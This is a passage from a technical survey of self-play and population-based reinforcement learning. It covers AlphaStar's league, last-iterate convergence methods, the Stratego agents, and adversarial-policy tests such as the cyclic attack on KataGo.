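The default is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favors the hardest opponents, more strongly for larger p. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use f(x) = x(1 − x), which favors opponents of about equal strength. For an agent with four possible opponents, the probabilities are:

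| Win rate against the opponent | Even draw | (1 − x) | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 25% | 7% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 25% | 36% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 25% | 57% | 71% | 32% |

The weighting matters most when a large league contains one rare but effective counter-strategy. Suppose an agent beats 99 opponents 95% of the time and the hundredth only 10% of the time. If opponents are drawn uniformly, the hundredth appears in 1% of games, so training puts little pressure on the agent to beat it. With p = 1 it appears in 15% of games, and with p = 2 in 77%.

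Prioritizing hard opponents does not stop cycles by itself. In rock-paper-scissors with p = 2, an agent that always plays paper would face scissors in 80% of games and paper in the rest. Its best response is rock, and the same rule then leads it to scissors and back to paper. The method works better in games where one network can hold several counter-strategies and choose between them after seeing what the opponent does, as a StarCraft player can by scouting.

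Unlike basic PSRO, a league does not compute an equilibrium for training. People set the roles, shares and thresholds by hand, and no theorem guarantees convergence. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) describes the main agent's goal as beating everyone in the population, not only a subset chosen by game theory. A league keeps training the same main agent and produces that one agent instead of a mixture.

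### What each part contributes

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the league in a smaller setup with one faction, one map and 10 billion training steps. They rated the main agents by Elo against a fixed set of opponents and compared whole leagues by relative population performance, here expressed as a win rate.

| League | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
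| Main agents and main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| All three kinds | 1824 | 62% |

Both kinds of exploiters made the main agents stronger and the league much harder to exploit. Some of the Elo gain may come from the choice of test opponents, which included 20 league exploiters from the full AlphaStar run. Main agents trained with league exploiters had already practiced against that type of opponent. The comparison also does not show how much the main agents would have gained from longer training instead of exploiters.

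A second comparison used only main agents and varied their opponents. Its measure of forgetting was each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over the run.

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Half latest, half prioritized past versions | 1540 | 71% |
| Latest only (plain self-play) | 1519 | 46% |
| Prioritized past versions only | 1273 | about 70% |
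| All past versions equally (fictitious self-play) | 1143 | about 70% |

Plain self-play was only 21 Elo points behind the mixture, but it typically lost to at least one of its past versions. Fictitious self-play forgot much less but was almost 400 points weaker after the same number of steps. Training against a mix of both kinds of opponents was as fast as self-play and avoided the forgetting. It also needs no exploiters, so it is a good first step for a small project.

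In the full run, nearly all the cycles involved exploiters. Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles of three players in which each beats the next at least 70% of the time. About 3 million included an exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. The larger number of triples with exploiters explains only part of this gap. The three main agents would have added roughly 285 copies, so about one in 19,000 of their triples was a cycle, compared with about one in 40 of the triples with an exploiter. Successive copies of the same agent are similar, which also makes cycles among them rarer. The equilibrium of the whole league gave little weight to old players, another sign that the main agents were not cycling.

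### The role of human games

The league depended heavily on imitating human play. An agent trained without human data reached an Elo of 149, below the 418 of the game's built-in "very easy" opponent. The imitation network, trained on 971,000 recorded games, scored 936 before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning starting from that network raised the score only to 1020. Adding a penalty for drifting from the network's behavior raised it to 1400, and adding rewards for following build orders from human games raised it to 1540.

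The agent therefore had to stay close to human play even after a good start. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries flying units, it uses them badly at first and loses more games, so ordinary training steers it away from them. Human data keeps such strategies in use. On the spinning-top account, imitation also lets training start at a level where there are fewer weak strategies to cover.

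Exploiters benefit in the same way, because they repeatedly reset to the imitation network. If that network is weak, each new exploiter spends most of its time catching up with a main agent that never resets.

### Leagues with less compute

A league designed for AlphaStar's hardware can fail with less compute. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) first copied AlphaStar's setup in *TStarBot-X*, with one main agent and four exploiters, but generated game data at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate. They trained one faction on one map. In several attempts, the main agent settled on one of two early attacks within days, and the whole league used few types of units.

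Giving exploiters as many steps as in AlphaStar would have taken more than 10 days per attempt. With fewer steps, they could hardly catch up with the main agent, and the gap widened as training went on. Han and colleagues changed the exploiters in two ways:

- Some started from imitation networks that had received extra training on a particular unit or strategy. Six such networks gave the exploiters different directions to explore.
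- Instead of always starting over, an exploiter could continue from an earlier one that won 20% to 50% of its games against the main agent. If there were several, it took the one closest to 50%. If there were none, it went back to its imitation network.

In week-long tests, these changes made the main agent clearly stronger than the one from the copied setup, although the league as a whole improved only slightly. The final version also used hand-written rules for a few critical situations and, for the last 15 days, a penalty that kept each agent close to its previous copy. The penalty led to another large improvement, so the exploiters account for only part of the result. The finished agent won 35 of 36 games against four strong human players, but two of them, ranked one level below Grandmaster, were not playing their usual faction. The agent also had no camera restriction, unlike the final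 AlphaStar.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt AlphaStar's league in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* and also found that exploiters became less effective late in training. Their version, ROA-Star, gives most exploiters a specific strategy. Some start from the current main agent and refine one of its most successful strategies to look for weaknesses in how the main agent handles details. Others start from the imitation network and learn a strategy that the main agent cannot yet carry out properly.

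After five days of training, the rebuilt AlphaStar won 6% of games against its hardest opponent among the versions tested. The figure was 21% with the new exploiters, and 50% with both the exploiters and a component that predicts the opponent's strategy. In a separate comparison after ten days, the rebuilt AlphaStar had a worst-case win rate of 1% and an average of 70%, while ROA-Star had a worst-case win rate of 44% and an average of 84%. A high average win rate therefore doesn't rule out losing almost every game to one opponent.

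### Results outside StarCraft

In *FightLadder*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) compared a league with other methods on the fighting game Street Fighter II. They trained separate agents for the left and right sides of the screen, then trained a new opponent against the best agent from each method.

| Method | Training steps, left side (millions) | Elo (left / right) | Win rate of the new opponent (left / right) |
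|---|---|---|---|
| League | 647 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |
| PSRO | 176 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| Two agents learning against each other | 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |

The league produced the highest-rated agent, but a new opponent beat it almost every time. The simplest method produced an agent that was about as exploitable, with a fourteenth of the training steps. These agents started from a policy trained against the game's built-in opponent and had no human games to imitate. The result suggests that exploiters with a small training budget can raise an agent's rating without fixing most of its weaknesses.

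Some recent leagues have no exploiters. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained racing drones against their own past versions and a fixed pool of drones trained by other methods. In 64,000 simulated four-drone races, drones from this league finished more races than drones trained by fictitious self-play, which finished about 80%, and their average lap was 0.1 seconds faster. However, the league had an advantage because the test races included drones trained by the same methods as those in the fixed pool. Races with several drones are also not two-player zero-sum games, so the results are more about safe flying among varied opponents than about cycles.

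The evidence from language models concerns how to choose opponents. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) trained a pool of eight models in contests over math problems. Favoring the hardest opponents gave a score of 0.861, barely above the single-model baseline of 0.857, while moving gradually towards harder opponents gave 0.878. Both versions ran for only two iterations, so the result only weakly supports the idea behind x(1 − x), that a struggling agent learns little from very strong opponents.

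Training against a strong outside opponent may take fewer resources than running a league. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026), self-play raised a small model's win rate from 56.7% to 68.6% within 40 steps, about as fast as training against a fixed, larger model. Over longer training, a version that faced the larger model had the best results on unfamiliar games. That version also controlled only one seat and had frozen teammates, so the opponent may not be the only reason it did better.

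### What a league costs

Exploiters use most of the hardware in a league, although nobody intends to release them:

| | AlphaStar | TStarBot-X | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks in training | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| Chips | 384 TPUs | 144 GPUs | 256 GPUs |
| CPU cores | 50,400 | 13,440 | 18,400 |
| Days | 44 | 57 | 50 |
| Exploiters' share of training hardware | 75% | 67% | 75% |

The chips differ in speed, and AlphaStar covered three factions and four maps, while the other two each covered one faction and one map. Evaluation also takes compute. Han and colleagues played about 4 million games to build a payoff matrix from half of their 583 saved agents.

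A fixed-size league saves storage and testing. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), which trains a poker agent, lets a new agent replace the lowest-rated member if its own Elo is higher. The risk is that this rule deletes an opponent that is still needed. In the cycle with uneven odds, it would remove C first, even though only C beats A. It is safer to check which opponents still beat the current agent before deleting any. (*AlphaExploitem* also trains against a separate store of past versions and a set of deliberately flawed players, which reduces the danger.)

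### When exploiters stop being useful

The main exploiters in AlphaStar's league did worse as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents had become robust, and the main agents did improve against a separate set of 17 strategies. Han and colleagues concluded from the same league's payoff matrix that the main exploiters could rarely catch up, and that the compute used to train them should go elsewhere.

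Games against people suggest that weaknesses remained. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official ladder, but it played anonymously, so opponents had little chance to study it. Huang and colleagues report that some Grandmaster players beat it easily with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, an early attack with defensive towers. The 17 test strategies included a cannon rush, but the agents playing them were trained without exploiters and may have been less skilled than a human specialist. Huang and colleagues also had three professionals play 20 games each against ROA-Star. Its win rate started high but fell as the players learned its habits, and it won 32 of the 60 games overall.

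A falling exploiter win rate is therefore ambiguous. The most useful record for interpreting it is the reason each exploiter joined the league. If most join because their time ran out, and few reach the 70% threshold, they are no longer finding weaknesses. The opponent probabilities also help, since a frozen exploiter that the main agent always beats has zero probability of being selected and contributes nothing further to training. If all the exploiters use similar strategies, as in Han and colleagues' first attempts, adding more is unlikely to help.

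To find out whether the main agent is robust or the exploiters are too weak, one can train a single exploiter for several times the usual number of steps, or start it from a copy of the main agent. If it finds a weakness, the regular exploiters need more training or a better starting point. If several varied attempts fail, the compute is probably better used to train the main agent.

A flat Elo curve is a poor reason to stop the league. In *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining* (2026), where simulated agents learn to move by playing tag, new strategies kept appearing while ratings leveled off, though later agents were no longer stronger against everyone. Only the full table of match results shows whether the new strategies fix old weaknesses or bring them back.

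## Making a single agent converge without a population

Fictitious play, PSRO and leagues all deal with cycles by keeping old opponents. Another approach changes the learning rule so that an agent training only against itself settles at an equilibrium. The final policy, called the last iterate, is then good enough to release, and nobody has to store or choose opponents.

### Why gradient learners circle

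In one of the simplest zero-sum games, two players each choose a number, x and y, and the first pays the second xy. (If xy is negative, the second pays the first.) The equilibrium is x = y = 0, because a player whose opponent chooses zero gets nothing whatever they do. Suppose both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, the first to lower xy and the second to raise it:

new x = x − 0.1y

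new y = y + 0.1x

From (1, 0) the players move to (1, 0.1) and then to (0.99, 0.2). Each step is at right angles to the direction of the equilibrium, so they go around it, as an agent in the disc game does. Squaring and adding the two lines shows that each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1.01, and so the distance by about 1.005. After 1,000 steps the players have gone around almost 16 times and are about 145 times as far away as at the start.

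The players drift outward because their steps are finite. With infinitely small steps, they would still circle the equilibrium because of the game itself, but at a constant distance. In *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) prove a version of this for games such as poker. They study follow-the-regularized-leader, a family of learning rules that favor actions with high total past payoffs but keep some randomness. If the equilibrium mixes all actions, learners that follow these rules in continuous time keep returning close to policies they have already left.

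### The average and the last iterate

The average of all points on a circle is its center, so the average policy can approach an equilibrium while the policy itself never does. In the xy game, if the players start at a distance of 1 from equilibrium, they are 1.65 away after 10,000 steps of size 0.01, but their average position is within 0.03 of equilibrium. With 1,000 steps of size 0.1, they circle the equilibrium as many times, but each lap is so much larger than the one before that the average is still about 1.4 away.

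Averaging is easy when a policy is a short list of probabilities. With neural networks, averaging the weights does not generally produce the average of the policies, so users must keep every checkpoint or train a second network, as in neural fictitious self-play. In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) consider this overhead too large for language models, so they look for methods whose last iterate converges.

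Averaging the weights can still help in practice. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for a strategy game in which players see only the area around their territory. They kept a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last 1,000 iterations. From iteration 4,000 on, the averaged network beat the latest one at every checkpoint they tested. Its lead averaged 65 Elo points and was 32 at the end. They suggest one reason is that the average retains behavior against opponents that the latest network no longer meets.

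### Looking ahead

Plain gradient steps circle because each player reacts to where the other is now, and by the time the step is complete the other has moved. The extragradient method reacts to where the other player is about to be:

1. Take a trial step from the current point.
2. Compute the gradients at the trial point.
3. Return to the original point and take the real step with these gradients.

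In the xy game with step size 0.1, this gives

new x = 0.99x − 0.1y

new y = 0.99y + 0.1x

The factor of 0.99 pulls both numbers towards zero. Each step multiplies the squared distance from zero by 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, and therefore the distance by about 0.995. After 1,000 steps, about 0.7% of the original distance remains.

The extragradient method computes two gradients per step, which in reinforcement learning can mean playing twice as many games. Optimistic updates need only one gradient per step. They use twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which equals the next gradient if the gradient changes by the same amount as last time. In the xy game, they converge at almost the same rate as the extragradient method.

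Optimistic multiplicative weights applies this idea to probabilities. The learner keeps a base policy and a played policy. In each round, it multiplies the base probability of every action by e^(ηq), where η is the step size and q is the action's score against the previous played policy. It then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the new played policy. To get the next base policy, it repeats the calculation from the same base policy, using scores against the new played policy. In the cycle with uneven odds, close to the equilibrium and with η = 1, ordinary multiplicative weights moves about 0.6% further from the equilibrium per step, while the optimistic version moves about 0.7% closer.

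Chen and colleagues prove that the last iterate of this method converges exponentially fast after an initial phase, provided that some equilibrium uses every action. This condition is strong because many games contain actions that are never worth playing. If the equilibrium uses some action only rarely, the initial phase can be very long and the convergence after it very slow. They cite a 2024 proof that convergence can be arbitrarily slow even when each player has two actions. Their own proof also assumes exact scores. With scores from sampled games, the difference between two successive gradients may be mostly noise.

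### Regularizing towards a reference policy

The other repair penalizes a player for moving away from a reference policy. In the xy game, suppose each player's payoff is reduced by α/2 times the squared distance between their number and a reference number. With α = 0.1 and the reference at (1, 0), the gradients of the game and the penalty cancel out at about (0.01, 0.1). Learning can now converge, but to the equilibrium of this changed game, which is about 0.1 away from the original one. Training for longer with the same reference does not close that gap.

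Moving the reference to each new stopping point makes the agent converge to the equilibrium. If (0.01, 0.1) becomes the new reference, the next stopping point is about 0.01 from the equilibrium, and the one after that is about 0.001 away.

Magnetic mirror descent, from Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, is a simple update for the game with a fixed reference, which they call the magnet. The new policy π maximizes

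expected score − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, current policy),

where ρ is the magnet and KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The second term pulls the policy towards the magnet, and the third limits the size of the update. They prove exponentially fast convergence to the equilibrium of the changed game if η is at most α/L², where L measures how quickly the gradients change. In the xy game L is 1, and the update becomes

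new x = (x − ηy + αη × reference x) / (1 + αη),

with a plus sign before the game's gradient for y. With α and η both at 0.1, the distance to the stopping point shrinks by about 0.5% per step. With α at 0.01 and the same step size, it grows by about 0.4%. A weaker penalty puts the stopping point closer to the true equilibrium but requires smaller steps.

A uniform magnet gives every action the same probability, so the penalty works like the entropy bonus that policy gradient methods commonly use to reward randomness. In the cycle with uneven odds, this magnet with α = 0.1 leads to a mix of about 48% A, 21% B and 31% C. The exploitability of that mix is about 0.03, compared with 0.07 for an even split.

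Regularized Nash dynamics moves the reference in rounds:

1. Subtract α log(π(a)/ρ(a)) from a player's reward for taking action a, and add the same amount to the opponent's, so the game stays zero-sum.
2. Train until the policies settle.
3. Make the resulting policies the new references and start again.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the method with matching pennies, where both players should choose heads half the time. With α = 0.2 and references that choose heads 99.9% of the time, one player chooses heads 89.6% of the time and the other 26.3% at the end of the first round. Solving the same equations for two more rounds gives about 47% and 39% after the second round, and about 48% and 50% after the third.

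If every round runs to its exact solution, the sequence converges to an equilibrium of the original game. Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, contrast this with magnetic mirror descent, whose guarantee covers only the changed game and therefore leaves some exploitability. In practice, users of that method reduce α during training. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, give the first proof that a policy gradient method in self-play approaches a regularized equilibrium in sequential games with hidden information. The guarantee covers the best policy of the run, which may not be the last, and finding that policy requires measuring exploitability.

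### Two agents for Stratego

Stratego is a demanding test for these methods. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag, and a piece's type stays hidden until it fights. DeepMind's DeepNash learned the game by regularized Nash dynamics, without human games or search. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked matches on the Gravon website and reached third place. These results were not due to the learning rule alone, because DeepNash also removed very unlikely actions and obvious mistakes from its play.

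Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, dispute that this made DeepNash a match for top humans. Most players had left Gravon by then, and those who remained did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness to exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, but most of the highest-ranked players who faced it won.

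The agent Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, the game's most decorated player. Niemeijer knew that the agent would not adapt, had three weeks to study it and earned a bonus for each win or draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. This is a much harder test than anonymous matches, but 20 games against one person cannot establish how exploitable an agent is.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
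|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | Moves in rounds | Fixed, with a penalty that shrinks during training |
| Search during play | No | Yes |
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 160 million |
| Training cost, as estimated by Sokota and colleagues | $3–4.5 million | Under $8,000 |

Ataraxos reduces the penalty and the size of its updates together, as the xy game suggests. When the team reduced the penalty too slowly, the agent remained weak. When they reduced it too fast, the agent improved quickly at first, then lost the variety in its play, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit.

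Search explains part of the agent's strength, raising its Elo rating from 2095 to 2218. But in Barrage, a version with eight pieces per player, the network won 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players without search. Its result against Niemeijer, the highest-ranked, was close, with 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws. The cost difference between the two Stratego agents also reflects a faster simulator and other engineering, so it does not fairly compare the two kinds of regularization.

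### Whether populations are needed

The most direct evidence comes from Rudolph and colleagues, who found that specialized methods failed to outperform well-tuned policy gradients. They used five games that were small enough to compute exploitability exactly but still had millions of distinct situations. They compared three policy gradient methods, PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent, with four specialized ones, including PSRO, neural fictitious self-play and regularized Nash dynamics. They tried 50 random settings of each method per game, then reran the best five with ten new random seeds. PSRO mostly did far worse than the policy gradient methods, and regularized Nash dynamics usually did worse too, despite its stronger guarantee.

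Four of the five games are variants of tic-tac-toe or Hex with hidden moves, and every run stopped after 10 million steps. The comparison used only the original versions of PSRO and neural fictitious self-play, which later variants may well beat. Rudolph and colleagues also did the tuning for the methods they expected to lose, though they published all their runs and settings. Competing methods have since had a stronger baseline to beat. In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a modified policy gradient method achieved more than 15% lower exploitability than tuned versions of PPO and magnetic mirror descent, with about 5% more computation.

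In Generals.io, a larger game, an agent using PPO with an entropy bonus trained only against its current self for seven days on four GPUs. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings of a two-month trial and won 189 games to 67 against the player the community regards as the best ever. Straka and colleagues did not train an adversary against it, so its exploitability is unknown.

In games where most actions are bad, a uniform reference keeps pulling the agent towards them. In *EMAgnet*, Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026) instead use a running average of the network's own weights as the reference, which gradually drops actions the agent has learned to avoid. They tested it on a form of rock-paper-scissors in which players must walk across a grid to make their move and forfeit if they end up in the wrong place. With the moving reference, the agent converged within 2 million steps, while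 an agent with a uniform reference learned nothing for about 7 million. The moving reference also led to lower exploitability in most of their other games.

That advantage did not carry over to Footsies, a simple fighting game built around moves that counter one another. *FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) compared EMAgnet and two versions of PPO with an agent trained against past opponents, which were sampled using the prioritization rule from AlphaStar's league. This agent beat the other three on average, and EMAgnet beat both versions of PPO. When newly trained adversaries played against all four, however, the agent trained against past opponents was significantly harder to exploit than EMAgnet, but not than either version of PPO. The methods were only lightly tuned, with five runs each, so this is weak evidence for any ranking.

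PPO with a strong entropy bonus is a sensible first attempt for a new project. Both the bonus and the learning rate should shrink over time. Keeping a running average of the weights adds almost no overhead. Past opponents are worth adding if stored checkpoints still beat the latest agent after the schedule is tuned, or if the game rewards long, precise sequences of actions that a strong entropy bonus makes hard to learn.

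## Testing the finished agent with a trained adversary

None of the training methods so far guarantees that a neural network is hard to exploit in a large game, so developers have to test the finished agent separately. They freeze it and train a new opponent, the adversary, whose only goal is to beat it. The exploiters in a league do much the same during training, but against agents that keep changing.

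Training an adversary against a frozen agent is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, as in PSRO. No opponent scores higher against the agent than a best response, so the adversary's score gives a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. If the adversary wins 97% of games, exploitability is at least 0.97 − 0.5 = 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5.

In small games, a computer can find the best response exactly, as *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does with linear programming. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) compared exact calculation with a trained adversary. In Leduc poker, the exact calculation took 30 microseconds and the adversary 150 seconds. The neural-network adversaries found 86% to 97% of the true exploitability in Leduc and liar's dice. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, which is too many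 for an exact calculation, so a trained adversary is the only option.

Matches against strong players are no substitute for testing an agent with a trained adversary. In Leduc poker, a near-equilibrium player beat a weak agent by only 30% of what a best response would have won.

Poker researchers also use the local best response, a method described in *OpenHoldem* (2020) that takes little compute. It looks one action ahead and assumes that the players only check or call after that. In a larger poker game, Timbers and colleagues found that it recovered 99% of the exploitability of a player who always calls, while their trained adversary recovered 69%. Against a player who acts at random, the local best response recovered only 65% and the trained adversary 99%. Both methods give lower bounds on exploitability, so it makes sense to run both and report the higher figure.

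### Access and budget

The best-known use of the test is an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learns by self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) let their adversary query KataGo's network on any position, but not see its weights. The adversary uses these queries to predict KataGo's replies when it looks ahead. Anyone who can run a copy of an agent can query it in this way.

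The adversary's training budget matters because, with enough compute, anyone could train a player that is simply stronger. Timbers and colleagues point out that in a game like chess, a strong program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as one that always resigns. The amount of training needed to find a winning strategy is therefore a more useful measure than exploitability alone. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, express this amount as a share of the compute used to train the agent. Any agent wins half its games against a copy of itself, so an adversary that needs as much compute as the agent to win half its games is not evidence of a weakness.

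A randomly initialized adversary loses every game against a strong agent, so it has little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained their adversary against an early KataGo checkpoint and moved to a stronger one whenever the adversary won more than half its games. Once they reached the final checkpoint, they gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used.

Testers also have to look at the adversary's games. One adversary trained by Tseng and colleagues learned to drag out 59% of its games until they hit the move limit, at which point the software scored the unfinished board. The problem disappeared once Tseng and colleagues scored such games as worse than an ordinary loss.

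### Why a failed attack proves little

A failed attack may only mean that the adversary needed more training or a better starting point. Timbers and colleagues attacked several checkpoints of a chess program, using 68 of Google's TPU chips for a day. The adversary beat a checkpoint from 50,000 training steps but none from 100,000 or later. The later checkpoints were still not robust, since even with search the program could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5. The adversary probably never won a game against them by chance, so it had no wins to learn from.

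The attack on KataGo could also have ended too early. After about 220 million training steps, which took roughly 1% as much compute as training KataGo, the adversary reliably beat KataGo without search but almost never won when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. The adversary needed more than twice as many steps to win most games against that much search.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for game situations where an agent blunders, which takes less compute than training an adversary. But the agent may never let an opponent reach those situations.

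### The attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained their first adversary with 0.13% of KataGo's training compute, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early. Under the computer rules that KataGo had trained on, KataGo got no points for areas that still contained enemy stones, so when the adversary passed too, the game ended and the adversary won. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped this, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

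The team then trained a second adversary against the patched KataGo, and it found a different weakness. The adversary places a small group of stones that looks lost and lures KataGo into surrounding it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. Even a human who has played for a few months could usually save the ring.

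This "cyclic" attack takes its name from the shape of the stones. It also works against KataGo without the patch:

| Positions KataGo searches per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman when it searches more than 128 positions per move. When it searched 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it lost 72% of 50 games to the adversary. With so few games, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, but any rate in that range is very high for a superhuman program. In five positions from games KataGo had lost, it still chose a losing move after searching a billion positions.

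The original estimate was that training the adversary took at most 14% as much compute as training KataGo. Tseng and colleagues later estimated about 10%. A checkpoint trained with about half that compute already won 94% of games against the patched program when the program searched 4,096 positions per move.

The adversary is a poor Go player. A member of the team who was new to the game beat it with both colors, and over more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about novice level. The adversary therefore beats KataGo, KataGo beats any amateur, and amateurs beat the adversary. (It did predict its human opponents' moves as if they were KataGo, which may have cost it some games.)

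Other networks share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot on the public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, an enormous advantage. For comparison, the top-ranked player Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026 with a two-stone advantage, according to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) on the Chinese news site 观察者网. In the deciding game, Shin avoided fights and secured territory, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. The two programs and settings differed, but the contrast shows that exploiting a specific weakness can help a player much more than general skill.

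### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary had lost all 400 test games against a version searching 1,600 positions. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the same network searching 4,096 positions.

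Tseng and colleagues continued this contest and tested two other defenses. The table shows the main attacks on each network. The compute column gives the adversary's total training compute, including that of any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the target's.

| Target | Positions searched | Compute | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
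| KataGo, December 2023 (new type of attack) | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| After nine rounds, fresh adversary | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

The new type of attack in the second row, which does not use a ring, gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, then uses the rule against repeating a board position to stop KataGo from recapturing. In early 2024, the developer added positions from both attacks on the December network to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the attacks' win rates fell from 65% to 3% and from 91% to 0%. But an older adversary, trained for another 293 GPU-days, found a larger ring that worked. The extra training used only 0.7% as much compute as KataGo's training had.

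For the second defense, the team alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo, keeping the earlier games in KataGo's training data. After nine rounds, KataGo could still beat all nine adversaries it had trained against. But it often lost to the final adversary, which was trained against this last version, and to a new one that had not trained against the intermediate versions. The new adversary's win rate dropped to 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions, so the defense made attacks harder. It also seems to have weakened KataGo somewhat in general play, since the original KataGo won 66% of games against the final version.

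Three of the intermediate versions had looked robust because the adversaries trained against them did badly. The final adversary beat all three, which suggests that the earlier adversaries had just got stuck during training. Adding many more rounds would take a lot of compute, because finding attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them.

The third defense replaced the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighborhoods, and its developer suspected that this makes large rings hard to judge. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, but it was vulnerable to rings too. By their own compute measure this result is weak, because the adversary had used more total compute than the transformer, though most of it went into the original attack on KataGo. The original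 adversary also won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 positions without any new training, which is better evidence that the two networks share the weakness. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines both types of network. According to Tseng and colleagues, this made the program more robust on ring positions but still vulnerable.

They consider self-play itself a likely cause. Both players in a self-play game have the same blind spot, so neither tries to exploit it and the training data rarely show its consequences. If so, more varied opponents should help. Both teams suggest PSRO and regularized dynamics as possible defenses, but neither tested them on Go. KataGo has kept training since these studies, and its website announced a new large network in April 2026, so the win rates may not apply to current versions.

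### Whether cycles fade near the top

Here a superhuman program is part of a cycle, although the spinning-top hypothesis predicts that cycles become rare among very strong players. Suppose the amateur always beats the adversary and always loses to KataGo, while the adversary beats KataGo 97% of the time. The Nash equilibrium then assigns a probability of about 34% each to KataGo and the adversary, and 32% to the amateur. Nash clustering would therefore put all three in one cluster, even though KataGo is far better than the other two at ordinary Go.

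One reply is that KataGo was not near the top in the relevant sense. Superhuman play can still be far from perfect, and a perfect player cannot be part of a cycle because it never loses on average. Adding a player who knows the trick also removes the cycle from the equilibrium. The Go expert on the team could beat KataGo with the trick and would presumably beat the adversary and the amateur without it, so the equilibrium would consist of the expert alone, with the other three agents still in a cycle below. The hypothesis predicts this structure, but a professional who does not know the trick could create a new cycle by beating the expert and losing to KataGo.

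This reply makes the hypothesis much less useful for training. If an agent counts as near the top only when nobody can exploit it, no successful attack can be evidence against the hypothesis. If height is instead measured by results against ordinary opponents, KataGo was near the top and the adversary near the bottom, so the cycle spans almost the whole range of skill. Most of the evidence for a narrow tip came from samples that included no adversaries trained against their strongest members, so those samples would miss a cycle like this one. Agents with high ratings, even superhuman ones, therefore still need the test.

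## Measuring cycles in preference data

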